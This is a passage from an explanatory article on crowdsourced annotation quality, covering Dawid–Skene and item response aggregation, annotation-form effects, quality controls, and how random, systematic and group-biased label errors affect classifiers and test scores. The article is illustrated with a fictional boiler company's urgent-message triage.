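| Ana only | 63 | 45 | Not urgent | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Ben only or Carl only | 10 | 10 | Not urgent | 0.18 | 1.00 |
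| Nobody | 1,787 | 5 | Not urgent | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In step 1, the majority vote labels 140 of the 2,000 messages urgent (7%). Step 2 shows that Ana marked 135 of those 140 urgent (96%), while Ben and Carl each marked 95 (68%). Among the other 1,860 messages, Ana marked 63 urgent (3.4%), while Ben and Carl each marked 5 (0.3%).

Step 3 takes a message that only Ana marked urgent. If it is urgent, the probability of this pattern is 0.07 × 0.96 × 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.0070, where 0.32 is how often Ben or Carl misses an urgent message. If it isn't urgent, the probability is 0.93 × 0.034 × 0.997 × 0.997 ≈ 0.0313. The probability that the message is urgent is therefore 0.0070 / (0.0070 + 0.0313), or 0.18. This is still below one half but no longer zero, so the next round of counting slightly raises Ana's estimated accuracy and slightly lowers Ben's and Carl's. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene describe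 in their abstract as "slow but sure", raises the probability above one half on the seventh pass and eventually settles at 0.71, which matches the 45 urgent messages out of 63.

The majority vote missed 60 of the 200 urgent messages, while the final Dawid–Skene labels missed 5 and included 18 false alarms. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains that taking logarithms turns the calculation into a weighted vote. On the first pass, Ben's "urgent" adds log(0.68/0.0027), or about 5.5, to the score for urgent, while his "not urgent" subtracts only about 1.1, because his "urgent" labels are much stronger evidence than his "not urgent" labels.

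The example favors the method because the invented annotators fit its assumptions exactly. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists two of these assumptions, that each annotator behaves the same way throughout and that their errors are independent once the correct label is known. If Ben and Carl had both learned that "no rush" means not urgent, the method would count their shared mistake as two separate pieces of evidence and rate Ana as less accurate for disagreeing. It uses only how far people agree with each other, which is why *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) describes it as "a popularity contest for labels". A group that agrees on its wrong answers beforehand is therefore much more dangerous than one person who reverses every label on purpose. The lone person does little damage because the confusion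 matrix shows the reversal and the method inverts that person's votes.

The method also needs enough data. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that the number of quantities to estimate grows with the number of annotators times the square of the number of labels. Each annotator's table has four entries when there are two labels, but a million for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Having only two annotators is a separate problem. With two labels, their votes can form four patterns, which give three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns (two error rates for each annotator and the share of urgent messages), so many different answers fit equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a project that used Dawid–Skene to combine the labels of two language models, and started the calculation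 from 400 human labels. Without these or similar information, the result would have depended heavily on the starting guess.

### Adding the difficulty of the item

Under Dawid–Skene, an error on a hard message counts against an annotator as much as an error on an easy one. Item response models, which come from the study of school and psychological tests, account for difficulty by treating annotators as test takers and messages as questions. The simplest version gives each annotator an ability θ and each message a difficulty β, and sets the probability of a correct label to σ(θ − β), where σ is the logistic function, as in the reward model. An annotator with an ability of 1 has a 95% chance of correctly labelling an easy message (β = −2), a 50% chance when β = 1, and a 27% chance when β = 2. The message about the 86-year-old father might be as difficult as the last of these, since "No rush"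 could mislead more readers than it helps.

A second version multiplies the difference by a discrimination value α, which is high for items that sharply separate good annotators from poor ones, such as a message whose label depends on knowing what E4 means. A third adds a guessing rate *c*, so the probability becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)σ(α(θ − β)). Test makers normally know the right answers when they fit such models. Wullschleger and colleagues fitted them without the answers, by starting from the majority vote and then alternating between estimating labels and estimating abilities, much as Dawid–Skene does. They also built a combined model that gives each annotator a confusion matrix as well.

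The table gives their results for the simplest version of each model. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a method misses members of a category or wrongly includes non-members. The third column is the standard deviation of the annotators' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Spread of annotator accuracy | Majority vote, F1 | Dawid–Skene, F1 | Item response, F1 | Item response with confusion matrices, F1 |
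|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music clips | 4.2 | 24.4 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 78.6 |
| Film reviews | 5.6 | 17.2 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Lookalike animals | 5.0 | 14.6 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 84.6 |
| Sentence pairs | 10.0 | 12.4 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| Small photographs | 3.0 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
| Small photographs, many labels | 51.4 | 5.7 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

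Some version of the item response model came first on four of the six datasets, but the margins were small, and testing six versions gave the approach more chances to win. The bigger difference was between majority vote and the models, which gained 8 to 10 points on the music clips, where annotators varied most in skill, and almost nothing on the small photographs, where annotators were about equally good. This suggests that a project should find out how much its annotators differ before it adopts a model. Confusion matrices helped most with the lookalike animals, presumably because people mix up particular pairs of species.

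The number of labels per item that an item response model needs varies. The datasets had between 3 and 51. On the lookalike animals, Wullschleger and colleagues repeated the test with one, two, three and four labels per photograph, and the models beat the majority vote each time. With one label there is nothing to vote on, so that gain presumably lies in better confidence estimates. When they used the models to help train classifiers on artificial data, results improved only with enough labels per item, probably because discrimination is hard to estimate from a few votes. With plenty of labels, a model may not be worth using. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reports that majority voting beat most such models on many real datasets.

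The models' estimates of annotators are more trustworthy than their estimates of items. Wullschleger and colleagues compared their models with versions that had the correct answers. The estimates of annotator ability matched closely on every dataset but one. Estimates of item difficulty matched less well, and those of discrimination and guessing worse still. The models have more data on each annotator, who may label hundreds of messages, than on each message, which may get only five labels. The boiler company could therefore use such a model to decide who needs retraining, but should be more cautious about trusting its list of the hardest messages.

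### How the form changes the labels

All these methods compare annotators with each other, so none of them can detect an influence that affects everyone, such as the design of the on-screen form. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts of the same task, marking tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. Each layout used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions, and collected three labels per tweet.

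| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hateful first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All the tweets for hateful, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All the tweets for offensive, then all for hateful | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It needs the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common design. When annotators went through the whole set twice, each question got positive answers more often in the first round than in the second, perhaps because people were tired by then. Majority labels for individual tweets also differed between layouts, with an alpha between 0.48 and 0.60 for hateful. With only three votes per tweet, some of that disagreement would have appeared even between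 two groups who used the same layout.

In Beck's earlier experiment, separate screens had the opposite effect on offensive labels. According to Kern and colleagues, annotators there marked 40.0% of tweets offensive on a single screen and 34% to 35% on separate screens. A project therefore can't take a correction from another study, but it can split its own pilot at random between two forms and compare the results.

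The order of items and the choice of scale also affect labels. Beck describes a contrast effect, in which annotators rated a tweet as less hateful if the one before it was more hateful. Randomizing the order spreads this effect evenly over the items. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, notes that fine-grained rating scales produce more variation than yes-or-no questions. A five-point urgency scale would therefore produce lower agreement than a yes-or-no question, even if the annotators were equally careful.

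### Controls before the work starts

Guidelines and pilot rounds are the main defence against errors that everyone shares, because this is when people discuss what the labels mean. *The Shape of Power* (2026), a project that labelled power relations in film dialogue, ran two pilots. In the first, three team members worked from text alone. The team then shortened and reorganised the guidelines and added worked examples. In the second pilot, it also gave annotators the video of each scene. Designing the labels, writing the guidelines and running the pilots took seven months.

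Rädsch and colleagues (2024) studied 57,648 images and 924 annotators and found that improving the instructions had a larger effect than adding quality checks. Crowdworkers interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) had lost pay on earlier jobs when requesters gave too little guidance and then rejected the work. Longer instructions aren't automatically better, though. One of the workers said that extra detail meant more thinking and slower work. Beck suggests asking pilot annotators to explain each answer, which shows whether they read the categories as intended. That would be too slow for the full dataset but is practical for a few hundred items.

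A pilot can miss problems caused by rare cases. If one message in 500 mentions a smell of gas without asking for help, a random pilot of 100 messages has an 82% chance of containing none. Annotators have little reason to cheat during a pilot, but a manager in a hurry can get misleadingly good results by testing the guidelines on the people who wrote them.

A qualification test then checks whether each annotator has understood the guidelines. In *GUIDE* (2026), a dataset of people using design software, annotators had to classify example video clips correctly before they could start. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), annotators took a test, labelled the comments on 15 news articles and received feedback before the real work began.

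These tests exclude people who have misunderstood the task, but determined applicants can get past them. Someone who guesses on ten yes-or-no questions has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, and about a 43% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Someone who always answers "not urgent" will pass if eight of the ten test messages aren't urgent, so the test should contain a much higher share of urgent messages than the inbox does. Questions about the annotators themselves are even easier to cheat on. In an experiment that Beck cites, people claimed to be the parent of an autistic child about twice as often when the task required it. Several people may also share one account, so the person who passes the test may not be the one who does the work.

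Annotators who start well can get worse over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as they labelled about 3,500 tweets for sentiment after two rounds of training. Over seven batches, their agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60 on a version of kappa. The overall figure was 0.76, which is conventionally considered excellent, so it would have hidden the decline if reported alone. Two of the annotators also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

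Agreement had no meaningful link with annotators' speed, which many projects use as a warning sign, but it did vary with how close together in time they labelled a tweet. It was 0.98 when all three annotators labelled the tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the spread of work over many days with the university's exam calendar. The later batches also had the longest gaps, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the gap from that of tiredness. Agreement of 0.98 is also suspiciously high for a task in which the line between negative and neutral is blurred. The software hid each annotator's labels from the others, but it couldn't have stopped people in the same room from talking, and any project that rewards agreement gives its annotators a reason to confer.

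### Controls during and after the work

Gold items, which have known answers and look like ordinary work, test annotators while they are labelling. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), each annotator labelled 20 quotations with two such checks mixed in. The researchers chose the checks from items that earlier annotators had agreed on. They catch people who are guessing or not reading, but they are a poor measure of skill on hard cases, because the items with the most certain answers are usually easy. A wrong gold answer penalises annotators who label that item correctly.

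A few gold items can't measure accuracy precisely. An annotator who is right 80% of the time will usually score between 12 and 19 on 20 gold items, and one who is right 90% of the time between 15 and 20. Twenty items are enough to spot someone who is guessing, but not to rank two decent annotators. As in the qualification test, the company should include a much larger share of urgent messages in the gold items than a random draw would give.

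Annotators can learn to recognise gold items that appear too often, and they can tell each other which ones they are. Beck cites research on a large crowdworker forum whose members exchanged strategies. They mostly condemned outright cheating but accepted using loopholes or putting less effort into badly paid tasks. Beck also cites a study which found that people cheated less when they sensed they might get caught. This is a reason to tell annotators that checks exist, while replacing the gold items regularly.

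Hidden repeats test consistency without requiring a known answer. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) collected judgements of a rhetorical habit in research papers and showed two annotators 80 items a second time. One annotator kept 61 of their labels and the other kept 67, so about a fifth of the labels changed even though the items were the same. Annotators who are consistently wrong, or who always give the same answer, will still pass this check.

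In a second review, another person checks the finished label and accepts or corrects it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 2,784 people. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors but told participants that the suggestions came from an AI. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission.

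At these success rates, a review of the boiler company's labels would leave 36 out of every 200 errors uncorrected if all were slips, but 138 if all came from a misunderstood rule. The exact rates may not apply to the company, since the experiment used only ten tables and people may treat a colleague's label differently from a machine's. But it makes sense that misunderstandings are harder to catch, because a reviewer who has misunderstood the same rule as the annotator will see nothing to correct.

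The design of the review also affected the results. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical about AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors.

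Approving a label is usually faster than correcting it, so a reviewer paid by the item can earn more by approving everything. If only 2% of the labels are wrong, that reviewer will still be right 98% of the time. The way to catch this is to plant some wrong labels and count how many the reviewer finds.

Adjudication reserves the most expensive people for disputed items. Two or more annotators label each message, and an expert decides the ones on which they differ. Ana, Ben and Carl disagreed on 168 of their 2,000 messages. A perfect expert who read only those would leave five errors, compared with 60 after the majority vote and 23 after Dawid–Skene. The five are urgent messages that all three annotators missed, so the expert would never see them. If the annotators shared a wrong rule, there could be hundreds of these errors. Annotators who know that disagreements cause trouble may also start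 choosing the answer they expect others to give, which removes the disputes without improving the labels.

Reviewing only the items that someone has flagged is cheaper. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, two people labelled every comment, and a third saw only those that at least one of them had marked hateful. This works well when the class is rare. If two annotators each recognise 80% of the urgent messages and err independently, at least one of them will flag 960 of the company's 1,000, and the third annotator will never see the other 40.

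Projects can improve the next batch of labels by giving annotators feedback on errors found in the last one. For *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), a study of messages that spread fear of Muslims in Indian WhatsApp groups, annotators began with batches of 100 posts and moved up to 500 as they gained experience. The researchers showed them some of the errors from each batch before they started the next. Feedback corrects misunderstandings early and can remind annotators of rules they have begun to forget. But it also passes on the checker's mistakes and teaches annotators to predict what the checker wants. A rise in agreement after feedback is therefore weak evidence that the labels have become more correct, unless the annotators also do better on new gold items whose answers came from a source other than the checker. If feedback reveals which items were gold, the project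 can't use those items again.

### Do early checks cost less than late ones?

*Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines* (Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2026) argues that most projects check their labels too late. In the process it considers, a model drafts the labels, a person corrects them and a second person reviews the result. An automatic or human check could follow any of these three steps.

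Kothari and colleagues' mathematical model multiplies the share of wrong drafts by the share of errors that gets past each stage. If 15% of drafts are wrong, annotators fix 60% of those errors, and reviewers fix half of the rest, the final error rate is 0.15 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 3%. An extra check that catches half the errors reaching it cuts this to 1.5% wherever it comes in the process, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Timing changes the error rate only if the check works better at one stage than at another, and Kothari and colleagues say they don't know whether it does.

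The paper argues that catching an error before a person starts work saves the cost of annotation and review, while catching it at the end saves nothing. This holds if the project can repair the bad draft automatically or set the item aside. If the annotator still has to read the message to judge whether the draft is right, an early check saves only the time spent on the correction. The paper acknowledges that false alarms at the first stage also add work.

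The evidence for how much early checks save comes from other industries. Kothari and colleagues cite software studies in which faults found late cost 4 to 100 times as much to fix, and a manufacturing rule of thumb that puts prevention at $1, detection at $10 and correction after failure at $100. Their own cost table for annotation draws on their team's experience, and they label it illustrative. The gap in that table is modest. For a process with one annotator and one reviewer, an early check has a relative cost of 1.0 and a late one 1.3, and they rate the early check's quality lower.

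The paper found that the timing of checks gets little attention. Only 2 of the 47 research papers it surveyed stated when the checking took place, and none of the six annotation platforms it examined presented timing as a setting with documented advantages and drawbacks. These findings show a gap in the research, but they aren't evidence that early checks are cheaper. The researchers state that they do not prove their hypothesis.

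Finding a wrong labelling rule early can save a lot of relabelling. If the boiler company finds one in a pilot of 200 messages with three labels each, it has to redo at most 600 labels, compared with up to 30,000 if it finds the rule after labelling all 10,000 messages. But a single mistaken click takes one new label to correct, no matter when someone notices it. Early checks also can't catch problems that start later. Agreement among the Setswana annotators was 0.82 in the fourth batch but fell to 0.64 in the fifth.

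A direct test would run the same check at each stage, on the same items with known answers, and count the errors caught and the hours spent. Kothari and colleagues call for this experiment and don't know of anyone who has run it.

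## How wrong labels affect classifiers

Some wrong labels reach the training data despite every check. The harm they do depends on how many there are and which messages they are on. If 400 wrong labels are scattered at random over the boiler company's 10,000 messages, they do little harm to a good classifier, but if all 400 mark urgent messages as "not urgent", they change which messages staff see first.

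### The probability a classifier learns

Let *p* be the true probability that a message is urgent, given its text. It often lies between 0 and 1 because the text omits relevant facts. For example, of ten customers who write "It's doing it again, please ring me", perhaps three can smell gas. Suppose annotators mark a share *a* of the urgent messages "not urgent" and a share *b* of the others "urgent", and that these errors are random within each class.

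A message can then end up with the label "urgent" in two ways. Either it is urgent and the label is right, which has probability *p*(1 − *a*), or it isn't urgent and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)*b*. Adding the two gives:

observed probability = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b* = (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *b*

With enough data, a flexible classifier learns this observed probability instead of *p*. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula to distinguish errors that bias a classifier from errors that mostly don't.

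Equal error rates don't change the ideal decision. If *a* and *b* are both 0.2, the observed probability is 0.6*p* + 0.2. A message with *p* = 0.9 gets 0.74, one with *p* = 0.1 gets 0.26, and one with *p* = 0.5 stays at 0.5, so every message remains on the same side of one half. This holds for any equal rate below 50%. At 50%, every message gets 0.5 and the labels contain no information.

Wrong labels weaken the signal. The gap between the two messages above shrinks from 0.8 to 0.48 at a 20% error rate and would shrink to 0.16 at 40%, so the classifier needs more examples to detect it. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a number of examples that is enough to guarantee a good result. That number grows with 1/(1 − 2*a*)², where *a* is the error rate, so it is 2.8 times as large at a 20% error rate as with no errors, and 25 times as large at 40%.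 In practice a model may need fewer examples.

One-sided errors move the classifier's cut-off. If annotators miss 40% of urgent messages and make no other mistakes, then *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0, and the observed probability is 0.6*p*. This exceeds one half only when *p* is above 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The classifier will therefore leave a message with *p* = 0.7 for later, although most such messages are urgent. An emergency with *p* close to 1 still gets about 0.6 and goes to the front. Only 400 wrong labels, or 4% of the dataset, are enough to make the classifier wrongly delay messages with *p* between 0.5 and 0.83. The same 400 errors spread evenly over all the messages would leave the cut-off at one half.

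Label errors that are equally common in both directions are harmless only if the cut-off is one half. In the earlier example, missing an urgent message was ten times as bad as opening another one early, so staff opened anything with a probability above 9%. If 10% of labels are wrong in both directions, a message with a true probability *p* of being urgent has a probability of 0.8*p* + 0.1 of being labelled urgent, which is never below 10%. Staff who kept the 9% rule would therefore open every message early. The right cut-off on the model's output would be about 17%.

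However, as long as *a* + *b* is below 1, a message with a higher *p* also has a higher observed probability, so the wrong labels don't change the order of the messages. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) points out that the only remaining difficulty is finding the right cut-off.

### Random and systematic errors

All of this assumes that an annotator is equally likely to miss any urgent message, but some messages are easier to mislabel than others. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives a more general version of the formula, in which each item has its own error rates.

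Suppose annotators take "no rush" at face value and miss 60% of the urgent messages that contain it, but label everything else correctly. If a message with that phrase has a probability *p* of being urgent, its probability of being labelled urgent is 0.4*p*. This is never more than 0.4, so a classifier that learns the labels perfectly and uses a cut-off of 0.5 will never mark such a message urgent. No other single cut-off can fully correct this, because a "no rush" message with *p* = 0.9 gets 0.36 and ranks below an ordinary message with *p* = 0.5. If 100 of the 1,000 urgent messages contain the phrase, only 60 of the 10,000 labels are wrong.

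Random errors are unrelated to a message's content and tend to cancel out as the dataset grows. Systematic errors share a cause, such as a phrase, a type of customer or a bad rule, so more data with the same errors only teaches the classifier to reproduce the annotators' habit more exactly.

Deliberate sabotage of the training data is the worst case for a classifier. Diochnos reproduces a proof that if an adversary can rewrite both the text and the label of 4.8% of the examples, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below 5%, however large the dataset. Under the same theory, learning methods can tolerate random label flips at rates approaching 50%.

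### A hundred random labels for every clean one

The best-known evidence that classifiers tolerate bad labels comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added 100 randomly labelled examples to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for every correctly labelled one. A small neural network trained on this data still recognised 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

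A network can learn to recognise digits from data with a hundred random labels for every clean one because the right answer is still the most common label. The random labels give each of the ten digits about ten labels, and the clean label brings the right digit to about 11. During training, the effects of the random labels roughly cancel, leaving a small push towards the right answer. Rolnick and colleagues found that averaging over more examples at each step made the network more robust, which fits this explanation.

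The experiment doesn't justify careless labelling, because Rolnick and colleagues added bad labels to a fixed stock of good ones. A company that labels 10,000 messages carelessly loses a good label for every bad one it gets. The paper itself notes that clean labels always did better than the same quantity of noisy data. Making up for the noise also takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. In total, that is 22,000 examples in the first case and 510,000 in the second. (The formula in Diochnos's guarantee, applied to two classes, predicts that the number of clean labels should grow 4.6-fold between these cases, close to the fivefold growth in the experiment.)

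The errors were also a kind that networks tolerate more easily. In another test, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one, Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong digits more common than others. The network stayed accurate until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one. In the "no rush" example, the wrong label is more frequent than the right one. Finally, the researchers tuned the training separately for each level of noise and measured the results on clean test labels, which a careless project wouldn't have.

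### Errors closer to real ones

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) describes a test much closer to the boiler company's problem. Khan and Misri trained a model to answer questions about customer-support messages, such as which department should handle a message or how urgent it is, using 2,818 messages that a language model had written and labelled. They replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and scored the model on 1,065 test messages whose labels they had not changed.

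With clean training labels, the model's accuracy was 86.9%. Replacing 10% of the labels at random made no detectable difference, while replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and replacing 40% reduced it by 8.7. Errors did more damage when the wrong label was always the one the model most easily confused with the right one. Replacing 20% of the labels in this way lowered accuracy by 7.4 points to about 79.5%, roughly what the model achieved when trained on only 564 clean messages, a fifth of the data.

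These figures are rough because Khan and Misri ran each noisy version only once and used the test messages to find the most confusing answers, which may exaggerate the effect. They also didn't test whether the harm came from the answers being easy to confuse or just from the errors being concentrated on one answer. With noisy labels, the model's average confidence fell below its accuracy, which fits the formula's implication that label errors pull probabilities towards the middle.

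An earlier Google paper, *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), compared random errors with errors from the web. The researchers searched for pictures by category name and had three to five people check whether each picture matched. They then replaced between 5% and 80% of the pictures in two clean datasets with web pictures that didn't match their labels. For comparison, they gave random wrong labels to the same share of the original pictures.

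Web errors did much less harm than random ones. *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020) reports that a network trained on one of the datasets, which covers 196 car models, reached 66% accuracy with 60% web errors, against 9% with 60% random errors. The researchers suggest that web errors are milder because the wrong pictures resemble the right ones. Many also show something outside the dataset's categories, such as a fly labelled "ladybug". The network then learns something false about flies, but it isn't tested on flies. Similarly, Rolnick and colleagues found that mislabelled pictures from another dataset did only about half as much harm as mislabelled pictures from the same one. The boiler company can't count on its errors being milder in this way. Every message is either urgent or not, so each wrong label bears directly on the decision the model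 has to make.

The comparison also depends on when training stops. The table gives the highest accuracy during training and the accuracy at the end for the other dataset, which has 100 categories of everyday objects and animals.

| Share of wrong labels | Random errors, best moment | Random errors, end | Web errors, best moment | Web errors, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.1% | 83.3% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
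| 20% | 83.5% | 74.0% | 82.9% | 76.1% |
| 40% | 81.6% | 61.0% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| 60% | 80.5% | 40.9% | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| 80% | 76.1% | 19.7% | 76.3% | 64.6% |

If training stops at the best moment, random errors and web errors reduce accuracy by about the same amount. If it continues, random errors do much more damage. A network usually learns general patterns first and memorises individual wrong labels afterwards, so stopping early avoids most of the damage from random errors. Early stopping recovers less accuracy with web errors, and on the car pictures it sometimes recovered almost none. Finding the best moment to stop also requires clean labels. These networks had an advantage because they had already trained on ImageNet, the source of the 100 categories.

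### When errors fall on one group

In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) tested 22 kinds of classifier on 15 tabular datasets of the kind that hospitals, lenders and governments keep, ranging from 2,220 to 4 million rows. The labels in each dataset answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had high blood pressure. To simulate random error, the researchers flipped up to half of all the labels. To simulate biased error, they flipped 30% of the labels within one group, such as poor patients, mostly in one direction, which made about 7% of all the labels in the dataset wrong.

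Random errors did modest harm. The accuracy of CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, fell from 85.1% to 83.6% when 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, fell further, from 84.0% to 78.8%. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Jackson and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy for the best models at up to 40% noise, but their test compared averages over very different datasets, which makes a moderate drop hard to detect. Older methods lost more accuracy. A support vector machine, which separates the classes with a simple boundary, lost 5.3 points.

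Biased errors did far more damage than the same number of random errors. With about 7% of labels wrong, biased errors lowered the AUC of ResNet, a neural network, by 4.4% on average. Random errors lowered its AUC from 81.0% to 80.0% when 10% to 20% of labels were wrong, and to 76.9% when 30% to 40% were. For this model, biased errors therefore did about as much harm as five times as many random errors. On the blood pressure data, biased errors also reduced CatBoost's accuracy more than random errors did at the same overall rate.

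Unlike the random errors in the benchmark, the biased ones mostly run in one direction and all fall on one group. Jackson and colleagues didn't separate these two effects in their main comparison, but the formula suggests that both matter. Suppose the boiler company's annotators miss 30% of urgent messages from customers writing in a second language and none from anyone else. The classifier then marks a message from these customers as urgent only if *p* is above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, while the cut-off for everyone else stays at 0.5. If a fifth of the urgent messages come from these customers, only 60 of the 10,000 labels are wrong.

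Jackson and colleagues measured this kind of unequal treatment. One of their measures, equality of opportunity, compares how often a classifier recognises the true positive cases in each group. Biased errors widened the gap by an average of 21.6 percentage points. On data about unemployment, accuracy stayed near 97% for most models, but for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the gap grew from about 16 percentage points to as much as 79. Few people in these data are unemployed, so a classifier can treat one group very differently with almost no change in its overall accuracy. On data about deaths in intensive care, by contrast, AUC fell sharply while the fairness measures hardly changed.

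Random errors can affect groups unequally too. With 30% random label noise in data about colleges, the support vector machine's score on one measure of unfairness between veterans and non-veterans nearly doubled, from 0.065 to 0.124. Jackson and colleagues link this to groups in which positive cases are rare, because the same rate of flipped labels obscures more of the signal in those groups.

Choosing a different model helped only partly. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, lost a third less AUC to biased errors than the most robust tree-based method, but its results varied more with its settings. The best of the methods designed for fairness was fairly stable, but its AUC on clean data was about 24% below CatBoost's. The researchers also configured these methods with the feature the errors depended on, which a company would seldom know. They recommend checking a sample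 of labels from each sensitive group separately.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A wrong training label can change the model, while a wrong test label changes only the model's score. Wrong test labels still matter because the company uses that score to choose which model to use.

A model can be more accurate than its training labels, as the digit experiment showed, but wrong test labels limit the score it can get. For random label errors, Diochnos gives the measured error as *η* + (1 − 2*η*) × the true error, where *η* is the share of test labels that are wrong. With 10% of test labels wrong, a perfect model appears to have a 10% error rate, a model with a true error rate of 5% appears to have 14%, and one with 10% appears to have 18%. The better of the last two models still scores higher on average, but its lead shrinks from 5 points to 4. A larger test set makes the measured error rates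 more precise but doesn't bring them closer to the true ones.

Systematic labelling errors in a test set can make a worse model score higher than a better one. Suppose the test set has 2,000 messages, 200 of them urgent, and the annotators marked 80 of the urgent ones "not urgent" because they contain "no rush". A perfect model finds all 200, but 80 are counted as false alarms, so it scores 96%. A model that has learned the annotators' habit misses those 80 messages and scores 100%, so the company would pick it. This problem is most likely when the same people label both the training and the test data using the same guidelines, which is also the cheapest arrangement.

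*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, a study of ten widely used datasets, warns that wrong test labels could mislead practitioners about which model works best. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites that study for the point that a model's score against noisy labels can greatly overstate its true accuracy. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* found that measures of fairness are also sensitive to errors in both training and test labels. For example, if the test labels fail to mark second-language customers' urgent messages as urgent, a model that misses the same messages will look fair.

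Rolnick, Jiang, and Khan and Misri all used clean test labels, so their finding that random errors do limited harm is about true accuracy. A company with the same errors in its test set couldn't confirm this finding. If it can afford careful labels for only some of its messages, the test set is the best place to use them.

### What noise-robust training can repair

If the company knows its error rates, and they are the same for every message in a class, it can correct the bias. Rearranging the formula gives *p* = (observed probability − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*). With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0, an output of 0.45 becomes 0.75, so the message is classified as urgent. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) describes a similar correction applied after training. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) builds one into the loss instead, again dividing by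 1 − *a* − *b*. The division also magnifies chance variation, by a factor of five if both rates are 0.4.

Annotators' error rates are hard to measure when the class is rare. Suppose an expert checks 200 random messages and finds 20 urgent ones, 8 of which annotators missed. The best estimate of *a*, the share of urgent messages that annotators miss, is 0.4, but anything from about 0.2 to 0.6 is plausible. The right cut-off on the model's output could therefore be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

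Other methods don't need the rates. One is a robust loss, which limits how hard a single label can push the model. In the first section, a wrong "not urgent" label pushed with a strength of 0.9 against a model that had correctly given the message a 0.9 probability of being urgent. A common robust loss, generalised cross-entropy, multiplies each push by the probability that the model gave to the label, raised to a power such as 0.7. The model gave "not urgent" a probability of 0.1, and 0.1 to the power 0.7 is about 0.2, so the push falls to 0.18. But the same rule also weakens correct labels on difficult messages that the model hasn't learned yet, because it depends on the model's probability and not on whether the label is correct. When the model gave the boiler message a 0.2 probability of being urgent, the correct label "urgent" pushed with a strength of 0.8, and the robust loss cuts this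 to 0.26.

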